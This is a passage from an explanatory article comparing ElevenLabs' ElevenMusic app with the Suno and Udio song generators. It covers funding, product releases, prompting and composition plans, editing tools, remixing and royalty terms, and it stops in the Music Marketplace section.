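# ElevenMusic: ElevenLabs' consumer AI music app compared with Suno and Udio

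## What ElevenMusic is and the market it entered

ElevenMusic is an app for making songs with artificial intelligence and listening to other people's AI songs. It is made by ElevenLabs, a London and New York company whose main business is synthetic speech. A user types a description of a song, which might include its genre, mood and subject, and receives a finished recording with or without vocals. ElevenLabs released the app for the iPhone on 1 April 2026, and it now also runs in web browsers. *ElevenMusic*, an October entry in Gizmodo's software guide (Roques, 2026), put the app's output at more than a million songs a month.

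Two American start-ups, Suno and Udio, were already selling song generators when ElevenLabs entered the market, and the trade press has compared ElevenLabs' music products with theirs from the beginning.

### From a typed description to a song

All three services use a text-to-music model, an AI model that generates audio, often with sung vocals, from a written description called a prompt. A prompt can be just a few words. On the Apple App Store's *Suno* page, the company suggests that newcomers try "Create a rap song about walking my dog". WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026), an Associated Press profile of Suno and Udio, describes Suno's chief executive and one of his researchers requesting Afrobeat, flute and drums at 90 beats per minute. They liked the flute in the resulting rhythm track but found the percussion lacking, so they revised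 the track with editing tools.

The sample prompts that ElevenLabs' staff wrote in *Eleven Music is Here*, the August 2025 post announcing its music model, are more specific. Several resemble a producer's notes, such as slow indie rock with reverb-soaked vocals and phased guitars, or a 1950s crooner with vinyl crackle.

The model has learned from a large stock of recordings how words and sounds go together, and it generates the complete mix as audio, without human players or singers. Udio promised a finished track in under 40 seconds when it launched in 2024. A Wall Street Journal passage that Human Progress reprinted said ElevenLabs' first version produced tracks "within minutes", while Roques says the current one takes a few seconds.

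Each request to the model, called a generation, uses computing time, so the services limit how many a user can make. Suno and Udio do this with credits. At Suno, 50 credits make ten songs, according to its *What type of plan do I have?*, so each song uses five. Udio uses one credit for a 32-second song and two for a 130-second song, according to its *Credits and credit limits*. Each Udio request returns two songs, so a request for the longer kind uses four credits. A thousand credits would therefore make 200 songs at Suno or 500 130-second songs at Udio. ElevenMusic launched with a simpler limit of seven songs a day for people who don't pay.

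### Suno and Udio in early 2026

Suno was much the larger of the two. Mikey Shulman and his co-founders started the company in 2022, and it is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 2026, Shulman announced that Suno had 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue (a year's subscription income at the current rate). He also said that more than 100 million people had used the service, the trade publication Music Business Worldwide reported in *Suno: We've hit 2M paid subscribers*. That total includes everyone who tried Suno once and left, so the number of paying subscribers is a better guide to its size. Investors had valued the company at $2.45 billion in November 2025.

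Udio came a year later. Its founders, several of them former Google DeepMind researchers, started it in 2023 and opened it to the public on 10 April 2024 with $10 million in seed money. Music Business Worldwide's *New AI-powered 'instant' music-making app Udio raises $10m* listed the musicians will.i.am and Common among the backers, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was a lead investor. Andreessen Horowitz also owns part of ElevenLabs and increased that stake in 2026.

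By the start of 2026, Udio had about 25 employees, and it had fewer users and less capital than Suno. It was also changing its product. The three major record labels (Universal, Sony and Warner) had sued both start-ups in 2024, and when Udio settled with Universal, it stopped its users from downloading the songs they had made. WBUR reported that many left in frustration. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, was by then planning a service in which fans could play with and alter songs by willing artists.

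A new app in April 2026 faced competition from Suno, which was large and growing, and Udio, which was small and had just given up a feature its users cared about. Treating them as a pair is therefore misleading for this period. The press named them together because they had launched within a few months of each other and the same companies had sued them.

Suno raised another $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, according to *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (Lazarus, 2026).

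### A voice company turns to music

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski founded ElevenLabs in 2022. Their first product turned text into speech that could pass for human, and the company later added transcription, dubbing, sound effects and voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations with a business's customers. It ended 2025 with more than $330 million in annual recurring revenue and credited its growth mainly to business customers such as Deutsche Telekom and Revolut.

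On 4 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it had raised $500 million in a Series D round led by Sequoia Capital, at a valuation of $11 billion. Several reposts of the news wrongly call it a Series C. The Series C raised $180 million in January 2025, at a valuation of $3.3 billion. In the autumn of 2025, ElevenLabs let its employees sell shares at a price that implied a valuation of $6.6 billion.

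The two companies had similar revenues. ElevenLabs earned at a rate of about $330 million a year from its whole range of products, and Suno reached $300 million from songs alone. But investors valued ElevenLabs at roughly 33 times its yearly revenue, and Suno at about 12 times the $200 million that the Wall Street Journal reported at the time of its November round. Suno's unsettled lawsuits probably account for some of the gap. ElevenLabs entered consumer music with far more money than a newcomer usually has, and it didn't need the app to cover its costs soon.

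In August 2025, Staniszewski said that moving into music was "a natural progression" for an audio company, and that business partners and users had been asking for a music model. In the funding announcement, Dąbkowski likewise described a plan to build models for every kind of audio, including music, speech, transcription and dubbing.

This explains the model better than the app, because a company that wants background music for an advertisement doesn't need a phone app with charts and mood playlists. The same announcement presented three product lines, for large companies, professional creators and software developers, but no consumer music service, although the app was out two months later.

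One motive for the app came from ElevenLabs' existing voice library, which lets people upload a replica of their own voice and earn money each time a paying subscriber uses it. By March 2026 the company had paid out more than $11 million this way, and Staniszewski said he expected musicians to earn on a similar scale. A scheme like that needs an audience as well as contributors, and a listening app is one way to attract it. Derek Cournoyer, who works on music strategy at ElevenLabs, gave a different reason at the end of April, saying that fans would get "a more active way to experience the music they love". Suno's revenue must have been some encouragement too. It works out at about $150 a year for each paying subscriber, which shows that ordinary people will pay for AI music.

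### Five releases in nine months

ElevenLabs shared sample songs before it had a music product to sell. The songs were about three minutes long, and the technology news site The Decoder judged them roughly on par with those from Suno and Udio.

The first product, Eleven Music, launched on ElevenLabs' website on 5 August 2025. It had licensing deals from the first day with Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt, whereas Suno and Udio had both launched without any. Music Business Worldwide immediately compared it with Suno in *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals*. The Wall Street Journal was more wary, writing that ElevenLabs was entering "a fraught sphere".

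ElevenLabs followed this in January 2026 with The Eleven Album, a showcase of tracks that thirteen contributors made with the model's help. Some wrote over music it had generated, and others tried genres that were new to them. The famous contributors were Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel. *Introducing The Eleven Album* also lists Chris Lyons, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which is an investor in ElevenLabs, and two people whom ElevenLabs calls AI music artists. Because an investor's partner was among the performers, the album is weak evidence that musicians in general had taken to the tool.

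In March ElevenLabs opened the Music Marketplace, where people can offer songs they made with the model. Paying subscribers can download a song unchanged, remix it or license it for a video or game, and its creator earns from that use. Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11M to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace* traced the design to the company's voice library. Users had by then made about 14 million songs with the model since August 2025, all before the iPhone app came out.

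The app went live on Wednesday 1 April, after several weeks as an upcoming release on the App Store. It was free, with an optional Pro subscription at $9.99 a month. The fullest account is Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic iOS app, taking on Suno and Udio on mobile*, which placed ElevenLabs in "more direct competition" with two companies that already had established apps. The article reported features, prices and the 14 million songs, but not how many people had installed the app. On launch day, "taking on" could describe little more than the kind of product ElevenLabs had released, and the company was still advertising for someone to market music to consumers.

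Some accounts give a later launch date because of the fifth release. In the week of 30 April, ElevenLabs relaunched ElevenMusic as a streaming service with more than 4,000 independent and emerging artists whose songs users could play and remix. It also released The Eleven Album Vol. 2, eight tracks intended for remixing. The album's executive producer, Roahn Hylton, stressed that "real singers performed the vocals".

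The press changed its description accordingly. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform* mentioned licensed remixing in its headline, but not Suno or Udio. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up* focused on money, saying "Monetization is the pitch". It also noted that ElevenLabs had not disclosed how it would calculate artists' payments on the new service, which weakens that pitch.

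### One technology, several names

ElevenLabs' music products have names that are easy to confuse, but their prices and terms of use differ. "Eleven Music", in two words, is the name of both the model and the August 2025 web tool. ElevenLabs' technical documentation page *Eleven Music* defines the model as a "Text to Music model". "ElevenMusic", in one word, is the consumer app. ElevenCreative is a production suite for people who make videos, advertisements, podcasts and games, and it has its own music generator.

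| Name | What it is | Intended users | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven Music | The text-to-music model, and the web tool of August 2025 | Businesses, creators and developers | An ElevenLabs plan |
| ElevenMusic | The consumer app, on iPhone and the web | Musicians, hobbyists and listeners | Free, or its own Pro subscription |
| Music in ElevenCreative | A music generator inside a production suite; the Music Marketplace is here | Video makers, advertisers, game studios | Free, or credits from a paid ElevenLabs plan |

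White (2026), who runs user growth for the app at ElevenLabs, explains in *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* that the app and the ElevenCreative suite use the same underlying technology. They are billed separately, so an ElevenMusic Pro subscription includes no ElevenCreative credits, and users can't spend ElevenLabs credits in the app. Some features exist only in the app, including a conversational co-writer called Muse and the ability to remix songs by its community of independent artists.

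Even the specialist publication Music Business Worldwide has confused the names. In its report on the April streaming launch, it dated the first announcement of ElevenMusic to about eight months earlier, but the product ElevenLabs announced then was Eleven Music. A price or licence term in an older article may therefore apply to a different product from the one in the headline.

ElevenLabs and Suno both released new models in September 2026. On 9 September, Suno launched its v6 models in partnership with Warner and two other music companies and said it would retire all its earlier models, according to *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026). Two days later, ElevenLabs added Music v2.5 to ElevenMusic and announced new rules on what users may do with their songs (Mulliner, 2026, *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*).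 A listening test from the spring therefore compares models that neither company now presents as its best.

On the day between those two launches, ElevenLabs (2026) announced its first agreement with a major label, Universal. The first product under the agreement will be another platform, where fans can remix and reinterpret songs by participating artists. ElevenLabs describes the platform as new and still in development.

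## How a user makes a song: length, vocals, lyrics and style

When ElevenLabs introduced its music model in August 2025, the Wall Street Journal, in a passage reprinted by Human Progress, gave the example of a user asking for "a smooth jazz song with a '60s vibe and powerful lyrics" that would also be relaxing for a Friday afternoon. A prompt like that is enough to get a complete song from ElevenMusic, but it leaves most of the musical choices to the model.

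### The jazz song, from prompt to track

The user signs in, opens the Studio page and types a description into the prompt field. Instead of writing a sentence, they can combine ready-made tags for genre, mood and energy, such as "Dreamy" or "Driving". They choose a length, decide whether they want singing, and press Generate. Wieduwilt's May 2026 walkthrough, *How to Use ElevenMusic*, reported a wait of 30 to 60 seconds. A free user gets one version of the song, and a Pro subscriber can ask for up to four. Anyone who dislikes the result can change the prompt and try again, which uses another generation.

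According to ElevenLabs' *Best practices*, a guide to prompting for music in the ElevenCreative suite, every song needs a genre, a mood, instruments, a tempo and a production era. If the user leaves one out, the model makes "the most statistically likely choice", which ElevenLabs concedes is also the most average. The jazz prompt includes the genre, mood and era but no instruments or tempo, so the user will probably get the ones most common in recordings of that kind. The model also picks the singer, the key, the order of the sections and the subject of the lyrics, which are described only as "powerful".

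The prompt is also slightly contradictory. Smooth jazz became a genre only after the 1960s, and powerful lyrics don't obviously suit a relaxing afternoon. The user still gets a song, but has to listen to it to find out which parts of the prompt it follows.

ElevenLabs recommends more specific prompts. In its guide, "upbeat electronic track" becomes a description of French house at 122 beats per minute with filtered disco samples and a rooftop at sunset. The jazz request could likewise become 1960s vocal jazz at 80 beats per minute, with brushed drums, upright bass and a low female voice. But ElevenLabs acknowledges that longer prompts don't always give better songs, and it recommends a few evocative words to users who want a surprise. Wieduwilt found that stacked tags gave the model clearer direction than a sentence. He offered only one successful prompt and no side-by-side comparison, so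 the tip is worth trying but unproven.

Other failures happen when the user forgets to exclude unwanted sounds. ElevenLabs' example prompt for a gradual opening includes "start with just a shuffled drum loop", and without the word "just", other instruments come in early. A prompt for a drum loop needs the words "no melody" for the same reason. Wieduwilt's list of common problems also includes vocals that miss the intended mood.

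### Length, singing, words and style

Music Business Worldwide reported that the app had three settings at launch on 1 April: the song's length, whether it had lyrics, and the writing style. On the App Store page *ElevenMusic by ElevenLabs* (2026), ElevenLabs invited people to "shape melodies, vocals, and instrumentals", which suggests more control than those three settings gave. Wieduwilt's walkthrough from a month later covers more settings, including a separate field for the user's own lyrics, though some of these may have been available at launch.

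**Length.** In May the app's slider ran from 15 seconds to 5 minutes, with an automatic setting. ElevenLabs' separate web tool allows 3 seconds to 10 minutes, according to its user guide, *Music*. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* reported a five-minute maximum for developers when Music v2 came out in May, so ElevenLabs seems to have doubled it since.

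Suno's current models can generate up to eight minutes of music at once, according to Suno's *What's new in v6?*, but a song that long may not stay coherent. Suno's *v6 FAQ* recommends Max Mode, a setting that uses extra credits, for songs longer than two minutes and for keeping the voice and style consistent throughout a track.

Udio generates at most 130 seconds at a time, so users have to extend a song to make it longer. Udio's *Extend Your Song* explains how to add a new intro, a longer verse or an outro. The Decoder's *AI song generator Udio gets multiple new features*, which covered an early update, gave the maximum length as 15 minutes, or about 28 joined pieces from Udio's 32-second model.

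ElevenLabs' model usually adds vocals unless the user asks for none. To get an instrumental, the user turns on a switch in the app or writes "instrumental only" in the web tool. Wieduwilt advises setting the switch before generating, because removing a voice afterwards is harder. In the prompt, the user can also describe the delivery (whispered, belted, deadpan), ask for two singers in harmony, or give a time for the singing to begin. ElevenLabs' guide lists English, Spanish, German and Japanese among the languages for vocals.

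Suno also has an instrumental switch. Its Advanced mode adds a control for the singer's gender, according to Contrary Research. In ElevenMusic, users describe the type of voice in the prompt, as Roques explained in October.

**Lyrics.** A user can paste in finished lyrics or leave the field empty and have the app write them from the prompt. The model fits supplied lyrics to the chosen length, so a long poem doesn't suit a 15-second song.

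In May, the app let users choose a "writing engine" for generated lyrics. The Deep setting used a model from xAI and aimed for more nuanced words, Fast used one from OpenAI, and Auto chose for the user. ElevenLabs therefore appears to get the words from another company's language model and use its own model to sing them. Wieduwilt called ElevenMusic the first consumer song generator to offer a choice of model for each generation. This is true at most for lyrics, because Suno was already offering six music models that month, by Contrary Research's count.

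**Style.** ElevenLabs says studio terms strongly affect the sound. Its guide describes the same slow soul ballad three times, changing only the production words: a dry, close recording, a reverberant gospel room, and worn tape with dusty vinyl. For the jazz song, words like these would probably affect the sound more than "'60s vibe". People who don't know the terms can describe a place instead, such as a stairwell.

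The guide is less consistent about musical key. According to one passage, the model "often" matches the key a user asks for, and according to another, it keeps to a key precisely enough for musicians to layer other recordings on top. Someone who plans to add their own saxophone to the jazz song should check its key first.

Suno has sliders for how strange a song may be and how closely it follows the style description. Its newer Variety slider rewrites the user's style prompt, so Suno tells people who want full control to set it to zero. Udio lets users list styles they don't want, as The AI Musicpreneur's *Udio just rolled out 4 powerful new features* describes.

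Suno blocks direct requests to imitate a known artist or song, its chief product officer told Axios (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). ElevenLabs rejects copyrighted material in developers' style descriptions and suggests alternative wording.

### Writing a song as a plan

ElevenLabs also sells developers direct access to the model, so their own programs can request music. Each request can be an ordinary prompt or a composition plan, which is a structured list of the song's sections. ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* sets out the format for Music v2 and v2.5. A plan can have up to 30 sections, called chunks, each lasting 3 to 120 seconds, and the whole song can last up to ten minutes.

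Every section has five parts:

- The text holds the section's name in square brackets, then the lyrics. Sung sounds such as "ooh" go in round brackets, and short directions such as a guitar solo go in curly ones.
- The duration is in milliseconds.
- The positive styles, up to 50 of them, describe what the section should contain.
- The negative styles, again up to 50, describe what to keep out.
- The last setting controls how closely the section follows its neighbours, and can be low, medium or high.

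ElevenLabs' main example is a pop song at 120 beats per minute, with two 16-second verses, an 8-second pre-chorus, a 16-second chorus and an 8-second outro, for a total of 64 seconds. At that tempo a four-beat bar lasts two seconds, so each section is exactly eight or four bars long. A user who picks round numbers of seconds without checking them against the tempo could ask for a verse that ends in the middle of a bar.

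The jazz song could look like this as a plan, at 80 beats per minute, where a four-beat bar lasts three seconds:

| Section | Length | Text | Include | Exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intro | 12 s | None | 1960s vocal jazz, 80 BPM, F major, brushed drums, upright bass, soft piano, warm tape sound | Vocals, synthesizers |
| Verse | 24 s | Four lines of lyrics | Low female voice, conversational delivery | Belting |
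| Chorus | 24 s | Four lines of lyrics | Fuller voice, richer piano chords | Heavy drums |
| Solo | 24 s | {saxophone solo} | Breathy tenor saxophone | Vocals |
| Outro | 12 s | (mmm) | Piano slowing down, gentle ending | Abrupt ending |

The intro has the longest list of styles because the first section sets the tone and genre for the whole song. ElevenLabs recommends at least six or seven there. The styles have to be in English, but the lyrics can be in any language.

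Developers can generate a plan from a prompt of up to 4,100 characters, without using credits, and edit it before generating any audio, according to ElevenLabs' *Create composition plan*. In Classmethod's *ElevenLabs Music v2 composition plan*, a developer tried this with a prompt for a ten-second instrumental in the style of city pop, a glossy Japanese genre. The prompt asked for a soft intro, a brighter main groove and a clean ending, and the plan had those three sections. The intro was three seconds long, the minimum for any section, so a ten-second piece has no room for a fourth.

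A plan lets the user make decisions that a prompt leaves to the model. But the format has no field for notes or chords, so even a developer who fills in every line won't know the melody until they hear the audio.

### What ElevenLabs has disclosed about the model

ElevenLabs has documented in detail what the model accepts and returns, but its guides and launch posts don't describe the model's design, including whether it refines a whole stretch of audio out of random noise, as many image generators do, or predicts the sound piece by piece, as a language model does with words. They also omit the model's size and how many hours of music ElevenLabs trained it on.

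The planning format includes a setting for how closely a section follows its neighbours, which means the model can take the surrounding music into account when it generates one part. How it does this is unknown, so when ElevenLabs announces a better model, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from a new design, more recordings or longer training.

### Music v2 and v2.5

ElevenLabs has replaced the app's default model twice since the April launch. Music v2 arrived on 26 May. In *Introducing Music v2*, ElevenLabs promised better singing, playing and arrangements, and more reliable results in languages other than English. It also said a single song could now go from opera to heavy metal and back, keep up a fast rap, or include sound effects such as thunder.

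Music v2 also improved inpainting, which regenerates one part of a recording and leaves the rest unchanged. ElevenLabs' previous plan format had a version of this, but only business customers with special access can use it, according to ElevenLabs' *Compose detailed*. ElevenLabs presented the Music v2 version as a feature for everyone.

Music v2.5 followed on 11 September and became the default for songs made from a prompt or an uploaded track. Mulliner described the changes as richer melodies, more natural-sounding instruments, and more depth and layering. For the jazz song, the instruments would matter most, since an artificial-sounding piano is easy to notice in a small acoustic group. These descriptions all come from the company, and independent listening tests are a better guide to quality.

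ElevenLabs kept Music v2 available, and v2 is still the default in its web tool, so the same prompt can give different results in two ElevenLabs products. Suno, by contrast, retired its earlier models. Its users can still play their old songs, but they have to use the v6 models to make new versions of them. This is a loss for someone halfway through an album who liked the older sound, though Suno has published a tutorial on imitating it.

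### Composer and Muse

On 25 August, ElevenLabs released Composer, ElevenMusic's first dedicated editor for replacing part of a song, such as a bad chorus. ElevenLabs' *Composer* lists four ways to begin: the user's own lyrics, an existing track, a prompt or a blank page. The song then appears as separate sections, and the user can change the style, tempo, energy, instruments, key or length of any of them.

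Users can edit one section of a song in Composer without changing the rest. If the chorus is too loud, for example, they can select it, ask for softer drums, generate several takes, compare them side by side and keep one. They can also rewrite a line in the second verse and regenerate only that verse. Users can also swap, double or extend sections, or add an outro.

Much of this was catching up with Suno, which had offered section replacement since at least 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic* noted that Music v2 could already regenerate a selected section, and that Composer built an editor around that ability. Suno's *How to Use* explains that in its Song Editor, a user highlights a section, describes the change, previews the alternatives and then drags the boundary between old and new audio to smooth the join. ElevenLabs' announcement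 doesn't mention a control for smoothing the join, which matters most when a section changes key or tempo and its neighbours don't.

Suno offers more for people who work like producers. It released Suno Studio, a browser-based recording and mixing program, in September 2025. The August 2026 update added a trial version of a chat bar and support for MIDI, the standard format for passing notes between instruments and software.

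Muse, the app's conversational co-writer, came out two days after Composer and can take a user from an idea to a finished track, according to White. It suits the jazz prompt because the user can tell it whether "powerful" or "relaxing" matters more. ElevenLabs' separate web tool has a simpler option, a text box for instructions such as making the chorus more energetic or adding a guitar solo after the second verse. The tool doesn't apply these changes until the user clicks Generate, which is easy to miss.

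### Keeping a voice or a sound from song to song

Users used to have no reliable way to bring back a singer they liked for another song. In July, ElevenLabs released two features that address this. A Vocal is a reusable singing voice, and a Style is a reusable overall sound. Users can create either one by uploading their own music or choose one from ElevenLabs' library, and they can apply both to the same song. Mulliner's *Introducing Vocals, a consistent voice for your ElevenMusic songs* also describes Voice-to-Song, which turns a single voice recording into a finished track.

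Suno released its equivalent, Voices, first. It launched on desktop in March 2026 and on phones in August, when free users also got a limited version, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno brings its voice clone tool to iOS and Android*. Users record themselves singing, upload a file or choose a song from their Suno library. Suno removes any backing music, though unaccompanied recordings tend to work best.

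Suno then asks the user to read a short phrase aloud and compares the speech with the singing. According to Suno's *Voices*, this check is meant to stop people from copying the voices of collaborators or public figures. The check can fail in a noisy room. Even if a voice passes, it may not sound much like the user's in the finished song. Suno's *Voices FAQ* suggests turning up the Audio Influence slider when that happens.

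According to Mulliner's announcement, ElevenLabs instead screens every uploaded voice and music sample for copyright. Mulliner doesn't mention a spoken check. Copyright screening can catch a clip from a released record, but it would be much less useful against someone who uploads a friend's unreleased demo. Suno's spoken check looks stronger in that case.

References, which ElevenLabs released a day after Vocals, is for sounds that are hard to describe. The user uploads a track, and the model generates a new one with a similar style, set of instruments and feel. ElevenLabs says that a tune hummed into a phone is enough and that the new song doesn't copy its notes. The user can add a prompt to say what should be different, such as a female singer or slower drums. Mulliner's *Introducing References* gives a permitted length of 10 seconds to 5 minutes, but ElevenLabs' guide to its web tool puts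 the maximum at about 30 seconds.

ElevenLabs checks each upload against recordings that other people own and rejects matches, so a user can't upload a famous 1960s jazz record to get its sound. It also warns that results become less reliable when the request is far from the reference, such as when a user uploads a jazz track to make a rap song. To change the genre of an existing song, users can instead use the app's remix feature, which also works on other people's tracks.

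The app can also split a finished song into its drums, bass, vocals and melody, a process called stem separation. A newer section called Sounds generates short samples and loops, and users can adjust their tempo, key and number of bars. Suno also offers both kinds of tool.

### How the controls compare with Suno v6 and Udio

The table lists the main controls of the three services. ElevenMusic's length limit and number of versions date from May 2026, and several of Udio's entries come from help pages written in 2025.

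| Control | ElevenMusic | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest song in one generation | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 130 seconds |
| Versions per generation | 1 free, up to 4 on Pro | 2 | 2 |
| Lyrics | Own or generated | Own or generated | Generated, then edited by hand or with AI |
| Input besides text | Audio | Audio, images, video | Audio |
| Changing one section | Composer | Plain-language request or Replace Section | Sessions, for paying subscribers |
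| Reusable voice or sound | Vocals, Styles | Voices, Custom Models | Styles |
| Choice of music model | v2.5 or v2 | v6, v6-wild or v6-mini | 32-second or 130-second model |

Suno offers three models. The standard v6 is meant to produce polished, predictable results, and v6-wild is meant to produce varied, unexpected ones. Both require a paid subscription, while the faster and lighter v6-mini is open to everyone. A subscriber could try the jazz prompt in v6-wild, find an odd but appealing bassline, and refine it in v6. ElevenMusic has no counterpart to v6-wild, and ElevenLabs' advice to write shorter prompts is a weak substitute because its model fills the gaps with average choices.

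The larger difference is in how users ask for changes. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) gives examples of one-sentence requests, such as having a gospel choir take over the chorus, changing a single word of the lyrics, or sampling a riff 45 seconds into a song, isolating the guitar and building a beat around it. Users can also request a mashup with the vocals from one of their songs, the drums from another and new lyrics. In Suno's Simple mode, v6 chooses the tool for each job, so users don't need to know which one to use. With Composer, users have to find the section and change its settings, which takes longer but makes it clearer what will change.

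Suno also accepts pictures and video as prompts, alone or mixed with text and audio. Shulman's example combines an image, a recording and a journal entry. Using many images or videos raises the price of a generation.

Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, argued that Suno's feature list is for people who already make music rather than those trying a song generator for fun. That is right about sampling and isolating instruments, but less convincing about image prompts and Simple mode, since making a song from a photograph takes no musical knowledge. Suno seems to be aiming for both groups, as does ElevenLabs, which released Composer and Muse in the same week.

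Udio's tools are older. Its *Sessions* describes a timeline on which paying subscribers can edit and extend a track, save different takes and undo changes. The timeline works only on songs they have made themselves. Udio's *Styles feature* is closer to ElevenLabs' References but differs in what users can start from. They can take the style of their own songs, an audio upload or another user's song on Udio, though Pro subscribers can change whether others may use the style of theirs.

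Udio's planned controls may differ from both competitors'. On the service it planned with Universal, each participating artist would decide what subscribers may do with a recording, according to *Universal Music Group and music generator Udio struck a deal*. Artists might let subscribers imitate their voice, change a song's style or blend the song with another artist's. For example, a user could start with a jazz singer's recording instead of a description of one, if the singer agreed.

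## Listening and remixing inside the app

People can use ElevenMusic without making any music. About half of the app works like Spotify, with stations, charts and new releases, but the songs come from ElevenLabs' model and the people who use it.

### The streaming half

When the iPhone app came out on 1 April, it had stations such as Focus, Energy, Relax, Late Night, Cosmic and Chill. It also had top charts, trending songs and new releases, a layout that Music Business Worldwide compared to a conventional streaming app. By October, Roques also found genre playlists, artist pages and weekly charts. *Introducing ElevenMusic*, ElevenLabs' post for the late-April relaunch, promised music curated to each user's taste but didn't explain how the app determines that taste.

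Mood stations suit this catalogue because most of its performers are unknown. Few people will look for a particular singer, and someone who wants background music for studying doesn't need to know who made it.

According to ElevenLabs' help page *What is ElevenMusic?*, every track on the platform comes from the company's own music model, so anyone who wants to hear Fleetwood Mac after an AI song has to open another app. The word "artist" is broader here than on Spotify. According to The AI Musicpreneur, users get a public artist profile when they publish their first song, and they can keep other songs private.

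### How a remix works

Suppose a listener comes across a jazz song they like but would prefer as a bossa nova. They would remix it like this:

1. They find the song in Explore, the app's discovery feed, and press its Remix button.
2. They write a prompt that describes the change, such as a bossa nova rhythm at a slower tempo.
3. The model generates a new track, which counts toward the user's daily limit just as a song made from scratch does.
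4. They keep the result to themselves or publish it on their own profile.

ElevenLabs' launch post gives genre and tempo as examples of what people can change. It doesn't mention lyrics, but users can open the track in Composer to change them.

A conventional remixer usually has the original recording's separate parts and can keep the singer's performance while replacing everything else. In ElevenMusic, the user describes the remix they want and the model generates it. The launch post doesn't explain how much of the original tune, words or voice is kept.

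ElevenLabs' *Music Terms*, updated in October 2026, forbid prompts that name any artist, songwriter, song, album, publisher or record label, or that include a distinctive piece of someone's lyrics. For example, a user could ask for 1970s country with a bright female voice but couldn't name Dolly Parton. The terms cover the model wherever ElevenLabs offers it, so they appear to apply to remixes too.

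Derek Cournoyer, the music strategist at ElevenLabs, hoped the service would be "a new gateway into DJing". That description is generous, because a DJ picks records and blends them in front of a crowd, and the features announced in the launch post don't include a way to combine two songs. The closest feature is changing a track's tempo.

### Four thousand artists and an album to remix

The relaunch in the last week of April gave listeners more music to start from. ElevenLabs said that over 4,000 independent and emerging artists were "already creating on the platform". If every track comes from the company's model, these are people who make songs with ElevenLabs' tools rather than bands bringing their back catalogues, and some may have joined only that month. The AI Musicpreneur described Explore as a feed of more than 4,000 tracks, which would be a very small catalogue for a streaming service.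 But ElevenLabs' number refers to artists, and the launch post gives no count of songs.

The main showcase was The Eleven Album Vol. 2, whose eight tracks feature Danger Twins, Justin Love, Kes, Lei Swan, Poison Ivory, Stefano and Skye Louise. Music Business Worldwide reported that the first volume featured famous names such as Liza Minnelli, while the second focused on lesser-known songwriters and producers who had worked on major records. Its executive producer, Roahn Hylton, has worked with Nicki Minaj, Ariana Grande and Ne-Yo.

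Hylton's assurance that real singers performed the vocals seems to conflict with the help page, which describes every track as a product of the model. Both can be true if, for example, a singer records over music that the model generated, as some contributors to the first album did. But the launch post doesn't list which parts of each song people performed, and listeners can't tell from the album's description.

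The musicians quoted at the launch were enthusiastic. Amy Stroup, who records as Danger Twins, liked that she could hear an idea take shape and invite others into the process. Her manager, Kevin Jonas Sr., said fans want to feel like part of the music. Both had a stake in the album, and ElevenLabs featured a Danger Twins song on the service's homepage, so the experience of an unknown musician among the other 4,000 would be a better test.

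### What the original artist receives

ElevenLabs lets people earn money from original songs and remixes. In a footnote to the launch post, it says earnings depend on listener engagement, eligibility thresholds and platform revenue, and refers readers to its Creator Royalty Terms. ElevenLabs' *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?* lists royalties among the benefits of the Pro subscription, so musicians have to pay for a subscription before they can earn royalties.

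The AI Musicpreneur's *You can now earn from AI music legally* gives the thresholds as 11,000 lifetime streams and 50 followers. The newsletter discloses that ElevenLabs is a partner, so it is probably reliable for the numbers but not for whether the scheme is a good deal. According to the article, the stream requirement keeps out spam. The requirement also keeps out most beginners, since a musician whose songs get 30 plays a day in total would need about a year to reach it.

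ElevenLabs pays qualifying musicians based on their share of all streams on the platform, so a remix can reduce the original artist's earnings by drawing plays away. Suppose ElevenLabs set aside $10,000 for a month in which users played songs a million times. A song with 10,000 plays would earn $100. If 4,000 of those plays went to a remix instead, the original would earn $60 and the remix $40, unless ElevenLabs passed some of the remixer's money to the original artist.

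The launch post doesn't mention any such split or describe how a remix credits the original song, although ElevenLabs told the press that its licensed model "prioritizes artist rights, attribution, and community". Credit matters because ElevenLabs argues to artists that remixes extend a song's life and bring it new listeners, and that only works if people who enjoy the remix can find the original.

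ElevenLabs separately pays some songwriters for letting it train the model on their work. Billboard's report on the relaunch, which Radio X republished, described an email that the publisher Kobalt sent its songwriters in 2025. Each participant would get a share of a royalty pool based on how many of their songs were in the training data. Kobalt would then adjust the shares for how popular the songs were on other digital services. A writer with 20 songs out of 10,000 would therefore start with 0.2% of the pool before the adjustment.

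That formula pays for training, regardless of who remixes what. Billboard couldn't determine whether the relaunch would change it. The email had also described a different business, a library of custom background music for studios and brands, which would add to the normal uses of a writer's songs without replacing them. A streaming app for ordinary fans competes more directly with those uses, so a songwriter who agreed in 2025 has reason to ask whether the pool has grown to match.

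### The Music Marketplace and the $11 million

ElevenLabs' Music Marketplace pays people in a simpler way, but it is part of the ElevenCreative suite and its customers aren't listeners. *Introducing the Music Marketplace in ElevenCreative* lists video makers, marketing teams, game developers and event producers as buyers. They choose among three licences, for social media, paid marketing and offline use.

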